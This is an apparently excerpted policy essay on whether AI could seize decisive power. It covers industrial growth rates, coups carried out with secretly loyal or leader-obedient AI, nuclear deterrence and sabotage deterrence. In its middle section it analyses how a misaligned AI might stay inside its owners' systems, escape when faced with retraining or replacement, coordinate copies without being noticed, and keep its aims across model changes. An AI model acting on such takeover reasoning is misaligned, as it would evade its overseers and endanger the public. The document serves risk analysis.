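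*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from better data. Binder used official tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, and calculated the fastest the whole system could grow if machines did all the work. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. The economy grows much more slowly today because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and because extra factories would have no workers. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be about 20 months.

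In the third stage, atomic-scale machines do the building. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide to how fast such machines could multiply. In good conditions, rats double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself in this way and also build whatever its owner wants, so these doubling times are of little help in estimating when the third stage could begin.

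Binder's figures for the second stage, like Davidson and Hadshar's, assume an industry that already has its robots and AI that can control them about as well as people control their bodies. In Binder's simulation of the change from today's economy, total production takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output currently doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise, but says output can't grow much faster than the current trend until new factories open.

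### Ten years for a thousandfold increase

A very fast intelligence explosion saves little time when an AI's plan depends on building a large industry. An industrial base that doubles every year takes ten years to grow 1,024-fold. If the AI directing it first went from human level to superintelligence in three days, the whole process would take ten years and three days, compared with thirteen years if that step took three years.

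Robots would probably get cheaper to make as their numbers grew, which would speed up the doublings. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Each case in the table starts with a doubling time of one year.

| The doubling time halves after... | Time for a thousandfold increase |
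|---|---|
| never | 10 years |
| every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| every doubling | 2 years |

Even the fastest case takes two years, and it requires costs to fall unusually quickly from the start. An AI could take less time if it developed atomic-scale manufacturing without first building a large industry. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this but don't say how likely it is.

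Tasks that only people can do may slow growth less than one would expect, because people can move to them from the tasks that robots take over. Binder calculates that if robots did 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He thinks minerals would slow growth little, since mining is only about 1 percent of output. Oil would run short, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

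A software lead of a few months would give a much smaller advantage in industry. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times a rival's production. At that rate, a four-month head start gives only 26 percent more.

Starting size also matters a great deal. A group with a millionth of the world's industry would need 20 yearly doublings to reach today's total. If a country with a quarter of the world's industry doubled its output every year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, it could outproduce the rest of the world combined in about 20 months. Other countries would presumably try to copy or stop it. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the whole world, and whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build human-level AI and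 then win the race to build factories.

### Taking over what already exists

An AI or a small group could avoid most of the wait by taking over machines, armies or governments that already exist. A company that wanted ten thousand combat robots of its own would have to build them without the state noticing. If the state had already bought ten thousand, someone would only have to gain control of them.

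Today, a coup needs soldiers, and many soldiers refuse to take part. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle if it surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think this could happen even in an established democracy and identify three factors that would make such a coup more likely.

One route to power is AI that openly obeys a single leader. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Some of the robots will then follow an illegal order from the head of state. If AI has also replaced civil servants and other workers, strikes and resignations will do little to stop the leader.

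Another is secret loyalty, where an AI seems to serve an institution but serves somebody else. A chief executive could use AIs that do research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could make their successors loyal to him too. Years later, an army might install one of these successors in its drones. He would need very few human accomplices, perhaps none.

The last is exclusive access, where only a few executives or officials have the best AI. They could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into robots the army already had. Davidson and colleagues add that even without military robots, an elected leader could use this AI to produce propaganda, find weaknesses in the constitution and gradually remove the checks on their power.

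AI systems don't yet have the abilities these scenarios need. Developers can train an AI to hide its aims, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception so far as basic and easy to discover. They also think it would currently be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing. They expect this to get easier once AI does most of the research, because fewer people will see how companies build their models.

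Plotters who rely on military AI also have to wait for armies to deploy enough of it. That could take years, but the armies pay for the machines and the plotters don't have to hide any factories. They may not need many machines, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. This would help, but it may not be enough, because small forces have staged coups before. If five suppliers each provided a fifth of an army's robots, each would still supply far more than a few battalions. To stop a coup, the other robots would have to recognise it as illegal and act against it at once, or people would have to order them to.

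A company might also gain control of a country without a coup, by growing faster than the rest of the economy until it owned nearly everything. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their main analysis. The takeover would be slow and visible, so the state would have many chances to intervene.

### Outlaw AI and AI in positions of trust

Compared with an outlaw, an AI that companies and governments already use would start with most of what it needed:

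| | Outlaw AI | Widely deployed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Rents or steals them and loses them when their owners notice | Runs on machines that its owners pay for and protect |
| Money | Earns it under false names | Handles its users' budgets and orders |
| Information | Has to break in or deceive people | Receives much of it from users |
| Force | Has to build, hack or recruit it | May already control military machines |
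| Main obstacles | Discovery and shutdown | Tests, limited permissions and replacement by a newer model |

An AI with aims of its own might therefore do better to stay with its owners. Escaping would give it freedom, but it would lose a secure supply of chips and a position of trust, and it would have to hide. Escape would make more sense if its owners were about to replace or retrain it, or if they gave it too little freedom to do anything useful.

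If an AI tries to gain power without leaving its owners' systems, they can record what it does and limit what each copy can access. Copies working for different customers would have to cooperate without anyone noticing. AI companies also replace their models often, so a ten-year plan would have to survive many changes of model, and each new model would need to share the aims of the last. A person who had secretly made the AI loyal to them could oversee those changes, but an AI acting for itself would have to manage them alone.

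A coup by people could also help an AI take control for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum discussion of the paper, argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with the job and can't easily use other people to restrain it.

Whoever won would at first control one country. Davidson and colleagues think the new rulers of the country with the most advanced AI might eventually gain control of the rest of the world. Other countries would still have their own armies, and some would have nuclear weapons.

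## Whether nuclear-armed rivals could be overcome

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted total control of the world would have to overcome all of them. Even if an AI or a government ran most of the world's industry and read most of its secrets, a rival that could still launch nuclear missiles would not have to obey it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gave the example of Russia in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on anything the Russian government considers vital, because Russia might respond with nuclear weapons.

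Russia's weapons protect it this well only because enough of them would survive an attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a *second-strike capability*. If two countries both have it, neither can attack first without suffering terrible damage in return.

### How an arsenal survives

The United States spreads its nuclear weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

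Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar hardly works through seawater, and engineers have made them so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single submarine could lose most of its cities. Silos can't be hidden, but a government that detects incoming missiles can launch its own before the attack lands, a policy called launch on warning.

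The crews also need an order to fire, so governments build underground headquarters and backup communication links, and some arrange in advance for officers to act if the leaders are dead. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do in that case. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a largely automatic system for ordering retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes such systems as a safeguard against a first strike that cripples a country's command. An attacker that cut communications to a force with delegated authority might set off the retaliation it was trying to prevent.

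### What an attacker would have to do

In the same interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, named three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy every weapon, cut the command network, or intercept whatever the enemy launches. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable. However, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large AI lead could combine all three by the mid-2030s. The table compares the two positions.

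| Task | How AI could help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Combine faint signals from sonar and satellites, and steer underwater drones | The size and noise of the oceans, decoys, and drones' short endurance |
| Find mobile launchers | Search constant satellite images | Tunnels, decoys and camouflage |
| Cut command | Find software flaws, or make warnings look unreliable | Networks with no outside connection, and delegated authority |
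| Intercept surviving missiles | Make interceptors cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers | More missiles |

Missile defence would need to improve the most. According to Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. A single submarine could launch many times that number.

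Pimpale argues that AI will make interceptors cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins the spending contest. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defending side would win. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he expects AI to cut military costs only about tenfold. An interceptor would then cost about $1 million, the same as a missile, and a defence that needed several interceptors for each missile would still lose the spending contest.

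His own evidence suggests an even smaller saving at first. At two rocket companies he examined, research and administration made up about half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only twofold or threefold. Further savings would have to come from cheaper production and parts. He argues that some are plausible because a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware, with testing and design making up much of the rest.

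Time is another problem for the attacker. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead to build all this, including about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He puts the current American lead over China at seven months. Unless that lead grew substantially, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished, and it would probably detect the interceptor launches.

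Some defences take years to change. The United States began building the first of its new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A defender that learned its submarines had become visible couldn't replace them in time. It would have to rely on quicker measures, such as decoys, tunnels, larger patrols and a higher state of alert.

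Experts at RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government on nuclear strategy since the 1940s, warned that even a modest improvement in locating missiles could make a country feel much less secure. Their report was covered by Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). A newer RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), examines the contest between hiding and finding, among others. It recommends that American forces use AI for deception and for operating with less central control, which suggests that AI is not about to make hiding impossible. But the report is about warfare in general, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear forces.

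Countries have come close to this kind of superiority before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale also describes a secret 1983 American study that found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States didn't attack. Its leaders could not have been sure that every part of an attack would work at once, and trying would have meant killing millions of people.

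### A hundred weapons and one shared weakness

The arithmetic of locating 100 hidden targets also applies to stopping 100 weapons. If the attacker has the same independent chance, *p*, of stopping each one, its chance of stopping them all is *p*^100.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | Chance of stopping all 100 | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
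| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker can stop 99 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons by combining several imperfect measures. If it finds 95 percent of the weapons, destroys 95 percent of those it finds, and intercepts 90 percent of the rest, each weapon has slightly less than a 1 percent chance of getting through. Even an attacker this successful would probably suffer retaliation.

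A shared weakness changes the calculation. If all 100 weapons depend on the same launch software, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling it, each weapon is as likely to fail as in the second row. But because they all fail together, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of complete success instead of 37 percent. The average number that get through is still one, but the attacker would face either none or all 100, whereas with independent failures it would usually face no more than two or three. An attacker who couldn't tolerate even one explosion would much prefer the shared flaw.

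A superintelligence that was very good at hacking might be more dangerous to a nuclear arsenal than one that was very good at finding submarines, because a single flaw might affect every kind of weapon. Defenders can reduce this risk by using different systems for different weapons. If silos, submarines and mobile launchers each had a separate flaw, and the attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of exploiting each one, its chance of disabling all three would fall to about 73 percent. A single leaked warning could also help the defender by putting every weapon on alert.

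A country could create a shared weakness in its nuclear forces by using the same AI for early warning, maintenance and communications. If that AI had secret loyalties, it would already be inside all of these systems. Horowitz (2026) thinks countries are more likely to add AI in dangerous ways if they doubt their second-strike forces. The countries most afraid of a disarming attack might therefore make their own arsenals easier to disable, or more likely to fire by mistake.

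### Sabotage before the weapons exist

A country that expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it would have a strong reason to stop the rival from building one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten every other country whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled the AI might use it to dominate everyone else, and an uncontrolled AI might itself do that or worse.

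Other countries would therefore sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and as a last resort use missiles. A government that expected this would not start the project, because it couldn't finish it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

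They think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because the data centres are large and easy to attack. The arrangement depends on that vulnerability, unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on weapons that can survive an attack. Burying a data centre deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to keep the arrangement stable by discussing in advance what would provoke sabotage, putting data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect them.

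Oscar Delaney, a researcher at an AI policy institute, tried to estimate how likely it is to work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case where the United States is ahead and gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give

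0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25 percent

These are one person's judgements, but they show how a persuasive argument can still be a poor forecast.

### Whether a rival could see the bid and stop it

Countries can sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence only if they notice it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies are likely to watch chips and data centres, while the decisive advance may be a new algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with an efficient model in January 2025. A software intelligence explosion would be even harder to see from outside, because it could run on chips a company already had. A data centre running AI researchers might look much like one answering customers' questions.

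False alarms could be as dangerous as missed ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is making a real bid. Spies would detect 90 percent of real bids, but would also raise the alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the bid is real is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 32 percent

If a government acted on every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit innocent projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, not just of their scheme, and that inspections would reduce it. This is a fair defence of inspections, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would be safe before governments had agreed to inspections.

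It is also unclear what should count as a bid for decisive power. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line for AI at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation entirely by themselves. But automation can arrive gradually. By Anthropic's count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, and no percentage along the way stood out as the moment to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used one to bring down the American power grid.

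Even if everyone could see a bid for decisive power, it might move too quickly to stop. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic David Abecassis thinks AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence in days or weeks. They reply that most forecasts put this at months to years. The forecasts and the length of current training runs support the longer estimate, but a government that has to plan for the worst case must still prepare for the shorter one.

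Sabotage has a mixed record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. With AI, a delay could be enough. If the leader were four months ahead, sabotage that set it back six months would put the saboteur in front. The former leader would then have the same reason to sabotage its rival, so both might slow down or both might escalate. Sabotage would be less effective once the model was trained, because the leader could hide copies of it, although it would still need chips to run them.

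The most serious objection is that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone even if everybody believes it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, argue that a country that gives up its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well keep going and hope the programme survives. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a country would keep racing if it expected a strong enough response. Even if one did, they argue, the threat of escalating sabotage would slow it down, make it spend money on protection, and push it towards less dangerous methods. This second argument supports only the weaker claim that sabotage can delay a rival rather than deter it.

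The threat is also hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. Hacking a data centre is a familiar kind of hostile act, but a missile strike on one could start a war between nuclear powers. If AI companies improved their security until hacking no longer worked, missile strikes might be the only threat left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

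All of these difficulties depend on how long a takeoff lasts:

| | Takeoff in days | Takeoff in months | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the bid | Probably too late | Possible with spies or inspectors inside the project | Likely, but no single step stands out |
| Time to act | Only for attacks prepared in advance | Enough for sabotage, hardly enough for a treaty | Enough for both |
| Effect of sabotage | None once the takeoff is over | Could wipe out the leader's advantage | The project can repair the damage or move underground |
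| Belief in the threat | Low, unless the response is automatic | Highest, because the danger is large and close | Low at each small step |

Sabotage looks most useful against a takeoff lasting months. If the takeoff lasted years, rivals could probably keep up and would have less need for sabotage. If it lasted days, a rival would have to attack before it began.

### The temptation to strike first

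Each side might attack early because it expected the other to. Arnold describes how this could spiral, since a government that thinks its rival is about to sabotage its AI has a reason to sabotage the rival's AI first, and the rival knows this.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this pressure with a nuclear standoff. Let *V* be the value of victory, *D* the damage from retaliation, and *π* the chance of disarming the enemy completely. Leaving out fixed costs, an attack is worthwhile only if

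*V > D × (1 − π) / π*

If an attack has a 37 percent chance of success, it makes sense only if victory is worth at least 1.7 times as much as avoiding retaliation. At 90 percent, victory has to be worth only about a ninth as much, and at 99 percent about a hundredth. A large improvement in the odds could therefore tempt a government that had never seriously considered attacking.

In a nuclear standoff, a country can usually wait safely because its weapons will still deter its rival tomorrow. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting is not safe because the loser has no second strike. But the model assumes that the first country with human-level AI would dominate completely, which is the point in dispute. If nuclear-armed submarines would still protect the loser, waiting could be safe in an AI race too.

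In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest ways to make waiting safer. They attribute much of the danger to the belief that whoever is first will win everything. They propose making AI systems and the industries behind them more resilient, so that neither side would gain much by attacking. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying easy to damage. Resilience lowers the temptation to strike first, but it also protects a company or government that really is trying to take over.

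A country that sabotaged the leader's AI project early would at least still have working nuclear weapons to discourage the leader from responding with full-scale war. If it waited until its arsenal was nearly useless, it would lose both that protection and its best chance to act. The decision would be hardest for a country such as Russia, which has a large arsenal but little AI of its own. Hendrycks and Khoja think such countries might prefer outright war if they lost hope of stopping the leader's project or stealing its models.

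### Control without a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons deter invasion well, but a government couldn't credibly threaten a nuclear strike over its officials' growing reliance on a foreign AI. If ministries, banks and armies handed over more work each year, no single step would be worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar loss of control, in which people give decisions to machines until they can no longer manage without the machines. By the time a government wanted to resist, the AI might be writing its intelligence reports and advising the officers who would have to carry out the government's orders.

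Persuasion could work the same way. An AI wouldn't have to find a submarine if it could convince the people in charge never to use it. But to control every nuclear power this way, it would have to persuade nine very different governments, and any one that became suspicious might disconnect its networks and warn the others.

A country could also try to outgrow its rivals. The example of the United States and Russia suggests that being fifteen times as rich isn't enough by itself, but a country that kept growing might eventually afford missile defences and surveillance that its rivals couldn't match. Pimpale thinks that if a country showed it could disarm its rival, the rival might surrender without a fight. For that to happen, the country would have to convince the rival's leaders that its system worked, though nobody could have tested it in a real war. If those leaders saw the system being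 built, they would have years to add weapons, look for allies or attack it before it was ready.

These slower methods seem more likely than a disarming strike to give someone control of nuclear-armed countries, but they don't fit the idea of a sudden takeover. Even a superintelligence that emerged in three days might need years to make other governments dependent on it.

### Whether an AI would fear retaliation

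People who command an AI have families, cities and their own lives to lose, but an AI acting for itself might not care about any of these. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that threats against a population can't deter a dictator who doesn't care about it, and they wouldn't deter such an AI either. In the formula above, its *D* would include only damage to things it needed.

A self-improving AI would at first depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, and a nuclear war would destroy these. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across a continent and set AI development back by years. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to avoid a war, even if it placed no value on human life. That reason would weaken once it had automated factories and hardened or widely scattered computers.

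A government might also not know whom to retaliate against. If copies of the AI ran in many countries, the AI would have no single homeland to threaten. If it hid its part in an attack, two nuclear powers might blame each other and go to war. That war could leave no government strong enough to resist the AI, but it could also destroy the AI.

Current models provide only weak evidence of how an AI would respond to nuclear threats. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models playing national leaders backed down after only 25 percent of their opponents' nuclear actions and more often escalated. The models had nothing real to lose, and their training data contain plenty of fiction about nuclear war, so the results may be a poor guide to how a system would act if its own survival were at risk. They are still a reason not to assume that nuclear threats would deter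 an AI as much as they deter people.
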